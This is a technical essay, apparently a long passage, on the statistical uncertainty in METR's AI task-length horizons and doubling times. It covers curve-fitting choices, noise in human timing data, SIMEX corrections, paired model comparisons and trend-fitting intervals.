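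The closest thing to a test on completely fresh tasks comes from the AI companies' own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. Faisal reports that Naam got about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times higher.

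These gaps are far greater than the differences between METR's first two suites. The bootstrap only describes variation among tasks like METR's, and employees' requests are a different kind of task, so the gaps don't show that the bootstrap is faulty. Naam's comparison relies on extrapolated horizons and one adjusted figure, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, the gaps suggest that changing the kind of task can change a horizon much more than drawing a new sample of the same kind.

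## Errors the published intervals leave out

The bootstrap redraws families, tasks and runs, but it fits the same kind of curve to every draw and keeps each task's human time fixed. If the curve has the wrong shape or the human times are wrong, the horizon can have an error that the interval doesn't reflect.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most useful test case because in March 2026 its horizon was closer to the end of the task suite than any other model's, so its estimate depended most on assumptions. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a correction would have to cut the 12-hour estimate by 56% or multiply it by 5.5 to move it outside that range.

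### Variance and bias

If METR's timing of each task is wrong by a random amount, some tasks come out too long and others too short, and the errors partly cancel when METR fits one curve to all of them. The remaining error makes the horizon estimate vary more from one task suite to the next, and a wider interval can account for this extra variance. The squares of independent standard errors add, so a second source of error with half the standard error of the first widens the interval by only about 12%.

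If every recorded time were half the true one, the errors would not cancel, and the estimated horizon would be half the true horizon however many tasks METR added. If the size of this bias is known, the correction is to shift the interval rather than widen it.

A bias that nobody corrects makes the interval miss the true value more often. For a symmetric 95% interval with normal errors, the coverage falls like this:

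| Size of the bias, as a share of the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| A quarter | 92% |
| Half | 83% |
| Three quarters | 69% |
| The whole distance | 50% |

A corrected estimate can therefore stay inside its original published interval even when such intervals contain the true value much less often than their stated confidence level implies. This matters because METR judged its own assumptions by whether the estimates under reasonable alternatives stayed inside the intervals.

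### A mistake in the curve fitting

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted h and β by maximising the weighted log-likelihood times 10, minus β². The β² term penalises steep slopes, so the fitted values weren't the most probable ones. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, calls it a mistake. METR fixed it by raising the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty's effect negligible.

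The penalty made each curve shallower, pivoting it around the centre of the model's informative tasks. For a strong model, that centre is at shorter tasks than the horizon, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, the centre is at longer tasks, and the estimate is too short. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, had less effect on models in the middle of the range, and generally raised 80% horizons.

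The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. On a logarithmic scale, that drop is about a quarter of the distance from the new estimate to its lower bound, so the mistake alone would have reduced the interval's coverage only slightly. But resampling could not have revealed it, because METR applied the same penalty to every draw.

### Why failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. The fitting method penalizes those failures heavily. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds the same penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the curve scores no better on them than a constant prediction of 50% would.

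A few failures on very short tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon by making the fitted curve shallower. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 0.7% predicted chance of failing a 10-second task. When METR counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, it got a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9, which lower that chance to 0.07%. The model's few real failures on such short tasks are therefore about ten times as probable under the shallower curve.

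Barry found a large effect on the 50% horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6. For models whose horizons are further below the longest tasks in the suite, results on longer tasks constrain the fitted curve. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 almost doubled, to more than two hours, so the same few failures raise its 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

### Eleven other ways to fit the results

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that predicted success never exceeds 99.5%. Barry based this cap loosely on human reliability research, in which people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another alternative adds some correlation between runs on the same task. A third uses the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve and so gives occasional failures on easy tasks a higher probability.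 A fourth uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis, which treats a failure as a death at some point during the task.

Two of the alternatives minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, so a failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts four times as much as one at 50%, instead of ten times. Four others drop the fixed formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

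For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most give a 50% horizon below METR's figure, by up to 35%, or about 7.8 hours. The largest drop is roughly half the distance from METR's figure to the lower bound of its published interval. Estimates for other models generally change less.

To compare the fits, Barry tested how well each predicts results left out of the fitting. For each model and each task family, the test removes that family, refits the model's curve to the other tasks, and scores the curve's predictions of the model's success on the removed tasks. Leaving out single tasks would make the test too easy, because similar tasks from the same family would still be in the data.

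A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models fit best on both scores. Barry found this by pulling each model's slope towards the average. Each increase in the pull improved the predictions, until all the slopes were equal. METR was therefore broadly right to use a penalty that pulled on the slopes, but its old penalty pulled them towards the wrong value.

With the shared slope, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours, 30% below METR's figure. A shared slope would also narrow the intervals, because most of the extra width above the estimate comes from not knowing the slope. In the imaginary suite with 14 tasks per doubling, the interval for a model whose horizon equals the longest task ran from the horizon divided by 2.0 to the horizon times 5.9. If the slope were known, it would run from the horizon divided by 1.9 to the horizon times 1.9.

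That improvement is real only if the models share a slope. A shared slope can predict better than separate ones even when the true slopes differ, because the separate estimates are so noisy. The test also checks predictions only on tasks in the suite, most of which are far shorter than 12 hours. The upper bound depends on tasks longer than any in the suite, and the test gives little evidence about those.

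### Relaxing the straight line

METR's curve and the shared-slope version both assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their first fit is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − β f(log t)

Here a is the model's ability, and f converts human time to difficulty. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it never decreases as tasks get longer. All the models share f and β, so only a differs between models.

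METR had written in January that a spline of this kind would be better than its two-parameter curve, but that it had kept the simpler method partly because it was easy to understand. Barry fitted a separate spline to each model, and these predicted less well than the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think a spline works better when the models share it.

Their second fit comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Each task gets its own difficulty, made up of three parts:

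difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of all the tasks in a family together, and the task effect is specific to one task. Both average zero, and their typical sizes can change with task length. The fit also allows a model's runs on the same task to be correlated, so repeated runs add less weight to that task than they would if they were independent.

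| Fit | Slope | Difficulty as tasks get longer | Families | Runs on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | One per model | Straight line in log time | Square-root weights | Independent |
| Shared-slope logistic curve | Shared | Straight line in log time | Square-root weights | Independent |
| Shared spline | Shared | Shared spline | Square-root weights | Independent |
| Item-response fit | Shared | Shared spline, plus each task's own difficulty | Family effects | Correlated |

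To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three weightings of the tasks. One score tests the 50% horizon directly, with a penalty of half a point for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one.

Both of their fits beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope curve beat METR's original on 11. The 12 measures all use the same runs, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 separate tests. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It came mainly from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. The curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the spline does little to settle how long Claude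 Opus 4.6's horizon is.

The six models stand out because their horizons lie between about 2 and 30 minutes, a nearly flat stretch that a straight line can't follow. The new fits put some of these models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

A flat stretch in f should also make the intervals wider. If difficulty rises only a third as fast with each doubling of task length as it does in METR's curve, the same error in a model's ability moves its horizon three times as far on a logarithmic scale. An interval that extends a factor of 2 each way would then extend a factor of 8, until it reaches the steeper parts of f on either side. For a model in the middle of the stretch, the data might be consistent with any horizon between 2 and 30 minutes.

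Nguyen and Fithian give new point estimates but no new intervals. After rescaling, the abilities from their item-response fit are almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and are closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates are. METR's method therefore seems to measure ability well but convert it to minutes with a rule that fails in one part of the range. If so, METR's interval for a model such as GPT-4 may be about right for the model's ability but too narrow for its horizon.

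They see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow a straight line either. If f has another flat stretch there, or an unusually steep one, METR's curve won't show it.

### Noise in the human times

All of these fits take the human times as given, as does the Bayesian fit in Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Barry modeled the time of each successful human attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random error, and estimated the size of the errors from tasks with several successful attempts. Barry checked expert estimates in a similar way, using tasks for which METR had made an estimate before anyone completed them.

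| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Range that holds 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 1.05 | within a factor of about 4 |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | within a factor of about 3 |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | within a factor of about 2 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | within a factor of about 1.6 |

The last two rows follow from the second row, because averaging n attempts divides the variance by n. By these figures, an expert estimate is about half as informative as a single successful attempt.

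Estimates of task length can be wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave the easy version of the contributor's task a length of 18 hours and the hard version 10.

Random errors of this size add little variance to a horizon. If the horizon effectively averages over 25 tasks, each with an error of 0.9 on the logarithmic scale, the average has an error of 0.9/√25, or 0.18. An interval that extends a factor of 2 each way has a standard error of 0.35. Combining the two errors gives 0.40, which makes the interval about 12% wider. ErnestScribbler found a similar increase, 14%, with the real data. If the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14% wider on a logarithmic scale, it would run from 4.7 to 84 hours.

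Even this may count some of the variance twice. The bootstrap draws each task together with its recorded time, so a task with a badly wrong time already adds to the differences between draws, as does a task that is unusually hard for its length. But the bootstrap can't show the bias these timing errors cause.

That bias is easiest to see among the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose 40 tasks all truly take eight hours, and experts estimate the length of each. At Barry's noise level, about 10 of them would be recorded as longer than 16 hours and about 4 as longer than 32. A model that can do half of all eight-hour tasks would seem to do half of the tasks recorded as 16 or 32 hours long. Real suites contain some tasks that are that long, but the longest recorded times are still more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. This makes the success curve too shallow and the horizons of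 the strongest models too long.

Noise in recorded task lengths has the opposite effect on 80% horizons, lowering them. Some long tasks are recorded as short, and when models fail them, the models look less reliable on short tasks than they are.

One check caps every human time at eight hours. Barry is confident that several of these tasks take at least that long, so the cap treats most of the apparent length beyond eight hours as error. The cap lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some of these models still have horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

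### Estimating the bias by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but it's easy to add more and see what happens. A method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, uses this to estimate what the result would be with no noise at all. Barry applied it as follows:

1. Assign each task a noise variance, using the values above. For a task with n successful attempts it is 0.78²/n, and for an expert estimate it is 1.05². SWAA tasks get none, because METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
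2. Multiply every human time by a random error with k times that variance, and do this 200 times to make 200 noisier datasets.
3. Fit the success curve to each dataset and divide its horizon by the original one.
4. Repeat for several values of k, and fit the formula e^(bk) to the ratios.
5. Set k to −1, which stands for taking away as much noise as the data already contain. The corrected horizon is the original times e^(−b).

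For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the noise in the data raises the estimated horizon by a little over half on average. Applying the formula in reverse to remove the existing noise lowers the estimate by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the bias coming from the end of the suite.

The correction makes the choice of curve less important. The first column of figures below comes from undoing the percentage changes that Barry reports.

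| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | With the recorded times | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic curve with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull curve | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Shared-slope logistic curve | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The highest of these four estimates is 43% above the lowest before the correction, and the gap is 15% afterwards. The shared-slope curve barely moves, probably because the slope is mostly determined by models whose horizons fall well within the suite's range of task lengths, and noise at the long end affects them less. The low estimate from the shared slope and the reduction from SIMEX may therefore largely correct the same problem, so adding them together would be wrong.

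SIMEX assumes that a formula still holds at noise levels lower than the data's, which nobody can observe. It also estimates only the average effect. When Barry added one extra dose of noise, the middle 95% of the results ranged from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. The effect of the noise in METR's actual human times is a single draw from a similar range, so it may have left the horizon unchanged or more than doubled it. Barry thinks the true reduction could be anything from 0% to 60% and warns against relying on the exact figures. A 60% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, just below its published interval.

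Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that are estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. This suggests a time horizon of eight hours or more, but METR may have overestimated how long many of these tasks take people.

### Failed human attempts and errors that all tasks share

The noise correction lowers the frontier horizons, but accounting for failed human attempts would raise them. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after four. METR records two hours. If the second person had continued and finished, they would have taken more than four hours, and the geometric mean of the two times would be at least 2.8 hours, 41% longer than METR's figure. Nearly half of the human attempts in TH1.0 failed, so this could affect many tasks.

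The problem is worst for long tasks with unpredictable lengths. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes them 1 to 100. If the times for both tasks come from successful attempts, they will be about the same, because people who would have needed 60 hours on the second task don't finish, so their times aren't in the data.

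ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. How much of that increase to accept depends on why people failed. Running out of time on a task they could do is good evidence that the task is long. But if they lacked the expertise, or quit because an easier task paid better, their failure is weak evidence of how long a qualified person would need. The true correction is probably positive, as METR accepts, but it could well be smaller than 28%.

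If all the human times have the same error, the horizon and both ends of its interval shift together. The slope and the fraction of successful runs don't change, so no one can detect the error from the models' results.

ErnestScribbler tested a shared error as large as the typical difference between people and found that it moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry's standard deviation of 0.78 for single attempts corresponds to a factor of 2.2, so the two analyses agree closely on how much people differ. It is less clear that a shared error could be that large, because the testers would all have to be about one standard deviation faster than average, or all about that much slower.

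Part of this is a question of definition. METR's contractors were much slower than its maintainers, but neither group's times are wrong, because they measure different people. The choice of average also matters. If people differ as much as Barry found, the arithmetic mean of many attempts would be about 36% longer than the geometric mean that METR uses.

Whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the error would grow with task length instead of being the same factor for all tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check for this bias.

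### Do reasonable choices stay inside the intervals?

METR concludes in its note that reasonable choices generally leave the horizons inside the published intervals. The table tests this for Claude Opus 4.6 by applying ErnestScribbler's general results to that model. It gives each shift as a percentage of the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval, measured on a logarithmic scale.

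| Change in the analysis | Resulting horizon | Share of the distance to the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 h | 13% to 20%, downwards |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | 35%, downwards |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 h | 44%, downwards |
| Lowest of the reasonable alternative curves | 7.8 h | 53%, downwards |
| SIMEX correction | 7.6 h | 55%, downwards |
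| SIMEX correction, Weibull curve, private tasks only | 5.2 h | 102%, downwards |
| Failed human attempts taken into account | 15 to 18 h | 14% to 23%, upwards |
| All human times too long by a factor of 2.3 | 5.2 h | 102%, downwards |
| All human times too short by a factor of 2.3 | 28 h | 49%, upwards |

METR's conclusion holds for each of Barry's changes on its own. One combination falls outside the published interval, but only by a few minutes, and it includes a smaller set of tasks, which is the kind of change the bootstrap already accounts for. However, several changes move the estimate about halfway to the lower bound. If SIMEX estimates the size of the bias correctly, the published interval has roughly 80% coverage, and the best response would be to shift it down to about 3.4 to 42 hours.

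It is also an easy test for this model, because its interval is so wide. The January interval for o3 ran from 74 to 201 minutes, a factor of about 1.65 each way. A shared error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times would move o3's horizon well outside that interval in either direction. Counting failed attempts would raise it at most three quarters of the way to the upper bound. Barry's own changes affect older models less, so they don't contradict METR's conclusion for those models. But Nguyen and Fithian's fits already contradict it for the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

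The corrections to the newest models also partly cancel. Cutting the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36% for noise and then raising it by 28% to 47% for failed attempts would give 9.8 to 11.3 hours, close to the 12 hours METR published. This combination is rough, because Barry measured the noise from successful attempts alone, and fully accounting for the failures would change the noise estimate too. A Bayesian analysis that handled both at once, with a distribution of possible lengths for each task instead of a single number, could give a different answer. Barry lists this as future work.

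## Comparing models and fitting the doubling time

An error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon but leaves the ratio between any two horizons unchanged. Errors from the choice of tasks also partly cancel in this ratio. METR can therefore compare two models, or estimate how fast the frontier is moving, more precisely than it can estimate any single horizon. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

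### Two models on the same tasks

Let A and B be the estimated log horizons of two models, measured in doublings, so that A − B = 1 means the first horizon is twice the second. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, both estimates come out too high. This shared error makes the covariance positive, so the difference between the estimates is less uncertain than if the errors were independent.

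Success rates on a few tasks of the same length show how this works. Suppose two models attempt six two-hour tasks.

| Task | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Mean | 33% | 58% | 25 points |
| Standard error | 17 points | 15 points | 11 points |

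The newer model leads by 25 points on average. The difference between the two models' scores varies much less from task to task than the scores themselves, so the standard error of the average difference is only 11 points. Combining the models' separate standard errors would give 23 points, and the lead would look like noise. The newer model also does at least as well as the older one on every task, which can't be seen from the separate averages.

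A paired bootstrap does the same for horizons. Each draw picks one set of families and tasks for both models, redraws each model's runs on those tasks, fits both curves and records the ratio of the two horizons. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. The share of draws in which the newer model has the longer horizon roughly measures the strength of the evidence that it is ahead. Drawing tasks separately for each model would lose the covariance, because one model could get an easy set while the other got a hard one.

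### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the matter

Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 hour, with an interval of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and another has a horizon of 2 hours, with an interval of 1 to 4 hours. The intervals overlap between 1 and 2 hours. The interval for the ratio of the two horizons depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
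|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The second model is clearly ahead if the correlation is 0.8, but the two could easily be equal if there is no correlation. The separate intervals are the same in every row, so a reader can't use them to determine which row applies.

Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether their horizons differ, even when the errors are independent. Intervals this wide stop overlapping only when one horizon is four times the other, but a ratio of 2.7 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because two independent errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at the same time.

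In METR's January 2026 figures for TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes (74 to 201) and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729). The intervals overlap. The ratio of the two horizons is 2.6, and if we treat the errors as independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, its interval is 1.1 to 6.4. That interval excludes 1, so under these assumptions Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 5.0.

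Pairing can't always show a significant difference between two models, though. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (117 to 480) on the same suite, so Claude Opus 4.5 led it by a factor of 1.5. That lead would be significant only if the correlation between their errors exceeded about 0.84.

The complaint that METR can't tell GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet relies on the overlap test. Kwa and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon at 18 minutes on TH1.0, more than three times the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. If Claude's confidence interval is about as wide as GPT-4's, the difference is statistically significant even if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

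When METR changed its evaluation software, it used a paired t-test, which looks at the difference in score on each task, and detected that GPT-4o and o3 scored higher with Vivaria than with Inspect. Judging by the intervals alone, the software seems to make no difference, because the Vivaria and Inspect intervals for these models overlap so much.

### How closely the errors move together

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they can complete. If two models' errors had that correlation, pairing would cut the standard error of the difference between the models by almost half, since √(1 − 0.73) is 0.52.

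The 0.73 correlation between models' results is higher than the correlation between the errors in their horizons, because part of it comes from task length. Nearly all models succeed on tasks of a few seconds and struggle with tasks of many hours. The success curve already accounts for length, so the errors in the horizon come from tasks that are harder or easier than others of the same length. If length explained half the variance in each model's results, the correlation between what remained would be (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46.

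The remaining correlation is probably still positive, because whatever makes a task unusually hard for its length, such as confusing instructions or an obscure programming library, tends to affect all models. Nguyen and Fithian build this into their item-response fit by giving each task a single difficulty for all models. The correlation should be strongest between models with similar horizons, since the same tasks determine both estimates. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's of 12 hours depend on almost entirely different tasks, so their errors should be only weakly correlated.

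Testing two models on the same tasks produces shared errors in their horizon estimates only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did far better than its predecessor on the RE-Bench tasks, so a draw with extra copies of those tasks would raise its estimated horizon much more than that of a model that fails them.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Estimating a doubling time extends the comparison from two models to a whole series, and forecasts depend heavily on the result. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1's 39-minute horizon to a one-month horizon (167 working hours), using a doubling time of 218 days. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the true horizons were all half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

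To estimate the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the log horizons by ordinary least squares. Let xᵢ be the release date of model i in months, x̄ the average release date, and yᵢ the model's log horizon in doublings. The slope of the line, in doublings per month, is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

and the doubling time is 1/b. Each horizon counts in proportion to how far its release date lies from the average, so the oldest and newest models have the most influence. Adding the same amount to every yᵢ has no effect, because the terms (xᵢ − x̄) sum to zero.

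Suppose six models come out four months apart, with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. Counting from the first release, the average release date is month 10, and the squared deviations from it sum to 280. The slope is 0.25 doublings per month, which gives a doubling time of 4 months. If METR overestimates all six horizons by a factor of two, the doubling time is still 4 months. The last column shows the effect of overestimating only one of them by that factor.

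| Release month | True horizon | Fitted doubling time with only this horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4.7 months |
| 4 | 2 hours | 4.4 months |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.1 months |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3.9 months |
| 16 | 16 hours | 3.7 months |
| 20 | 32 hours | 3.5 months |

All six horizons have errors. If the errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of σ doublings, the standard error of the slope is σ/√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². With σ = 0.6, each model's 95% interval extends by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction, a little wider than METR's usual intervals. The standard error of the slope is then 0.6/√280, or 0.036 doublings per month, so 95% of the fitted slopes fall between 0.18 and 0.32 doublings per month. These slopes correspond to doubling times of about 3.1 to 5.6 months.

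The doubling time estimate is much more precise than the horizons themselves. Its range covers a factor of 1.8 from end to end, compared with a factor of five for each model's interval. The main reason is that the horizons span five doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end is small by comparison. Kwa and colleagues' chart spans between 11 and 12 doublings, so the same error would be proportionally smaller there.

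A longer period therefore narrows the range more than a larger number of models does. Twelve models at the same four-month spacing would give a range of 3.6 to 4.4 months, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 months if all twelve came out within the original 20 months.

### When shared errors cancel and when they don't

If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the slope becomes

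Var(b) = σ²(1 − ρ)/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The part of the error that all models share moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. But models with similar horizons share more of their errors than models with very different horizons, so the correlation probably falls as the gap between horizons grows. The table compares this pattern with equal correlation between all pairs for the six models, with σ still at 0.6.

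| Correlation between errors | 95% range for a true doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 to 5.6 months |
| 0.5 between every pair | 3.3 to 5.0 months |
| 0.8 between every pair | 3.6 to 4.6 months |
| 0.8 between neighbours, fading to 0.33 between the first and last | 3.1 to 5.6 months |
| 0.5 between neighbours, fading to 0.03 between the first and last | 3.0 to 6.0 months |

When the correlation fades with distance, the benefit can disappear. Neighbouring models have similar errors, so averaging over them removes less noise, while the errors of the first and last models are too weakly correlated to cancel. In the last row, the correlation makes the doubling time less certain than it would be with independent errors.

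Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because the errors are highly correlated between models. Their conclusion is sound, but the wide range of the horizons is a stronger reason for it than the correlation. The correlation helps most when METR compares two models released around the same time.

Errors in the longest tasks change the slope of the fitted line, because those tasks mainly affect the newest models' horizons. If only the last of the six models had a 40% shorter horizon, as Claude Opus 4.6 did without the public tasks, the fitted doubling time would rise from 4 to 4.5 months. Correcting for noise in the human times would have a similar effect, because it also mainly lowers the newest models' horizons.

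Kwa and colleagues ran into a much larger tilt when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer would take. For issues in the category of under 15 minutes, they used an estimate of 3.9 minutes. Contractors took an average of 33 minutes on the four they tried. For issues in the category of one to four hours, the estimate was 120 minutes, and the two attempts averaged 132. Because the short estimates were so much too short, the weaker models' horizons were too:

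| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew by 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and by 5.9 on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' time estimates are a likely reason for the gap. The direction of the error is clear, but its size is uncertain because contractors timed only six of the issues.

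METR's own human times seem to affect the slope of the trend much less. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3. Most of those variations change all the horizons by similar amounts. Even if accounting for failed human attempts raised the oldest of the six horizons by 28% and the newest by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings, or 4%.

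One possible exception is the bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the measured trend would be too slow. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but only half the true length for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The recorded lengths would span 9.9 doublings and the true ones 10.9, so a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of about 3.6 months.

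### Bootstrapping the trend

A bootstrap for the doubling time has to refit the trend line for every draw. With shared draws, it samples one set of tasks, estimates every model's horizon on that set, fits the line and records its slope. With independent draws, it samples a separate set of tasks for each model before fitting the line.

Kwa and colleagues say that models' errors are correlated because sampling easy tasks raises the horizon estimates for all of them. This strongly suggests that they used the same task draws for every model, though they don't spell out the calculation. METR (2026) wrote in its March note on modelling assumptions that it computes intervals independently for each model, but it was describing the intervals for single horizons. Sharing draws wouldn't change those intervals, because each depends only on its own model's draws.

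The choice can greatly affect the interval for the trend. Independent draws treat all the errors as unrelated, so the interval is too wide if the real errors mostly shift the whole trend line up or down, and too narrow if they move neighbouring models together and tilt the line.

METR's original chart, which has 12 frontier models, is closer to the second case. The estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 depend mainly on the SWAA tasks, which come from only five families, while those for the nine later models depend mainly on HCAST and RE-Bench. Suppose the three early models share one error and the nine later ones share another, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. With the models' actual release dates, the interval around a doubling time of 207 days would be about 178 to 247 days. If each model's error were independent instead, the interval would be 191 to 226 days, about half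 as wide.

The published interval, 166 to 240 days, is about as wide as the one with shared errors. This is some further evidence that METR shares its task draws across models, but very large errors in GPT-2's horizon could make an interval from independent draws just as wide.

METR's interval for the doubling time extends 41 days below the estimate and 33 above. A symmetric error in the slope should instead make it extend further above than below, as it does in the six-model example. GPT-2 probably also explains this difference. Its horizon has a long lower tail, and a draw in which that horizon is very short gives a steep line and a short doubling time. GPT-2 also has more influence on the slope than any other model. Halving its horizon would shorten the doubling time by about 10 days, while halving o3's would lengthen it by about 5.

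Even with shared draws, this interval covers only the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It assumes a fixed list of models and release dates, and a different list would give a different line. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models in a separate analysis of their forecast. The scatter of the horizons around the line also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty from the choice of models. Their paper reports that the line explains at least 96% of the variance in the log horizons, so for 12 models the standard regression formula gives an interval for the doubling time no wider than about 181 to 242 days.

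The scatter and the bootstrap capture partly different errors, so their similar width doesn't mean either captures all the error. The scatter reflects real differences between models and independent errors in their horizons. It can't show an error that tilts the whole line, because every point would still lie close to the tilted line.

### The reported doubling times

METR has published doubling times for several periods and task suites. The table gives those for 50% horizons.

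| Source | Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to April 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.0 for models before 2023, then TH1.1 | 196 days (6.5 months) | none given |
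| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
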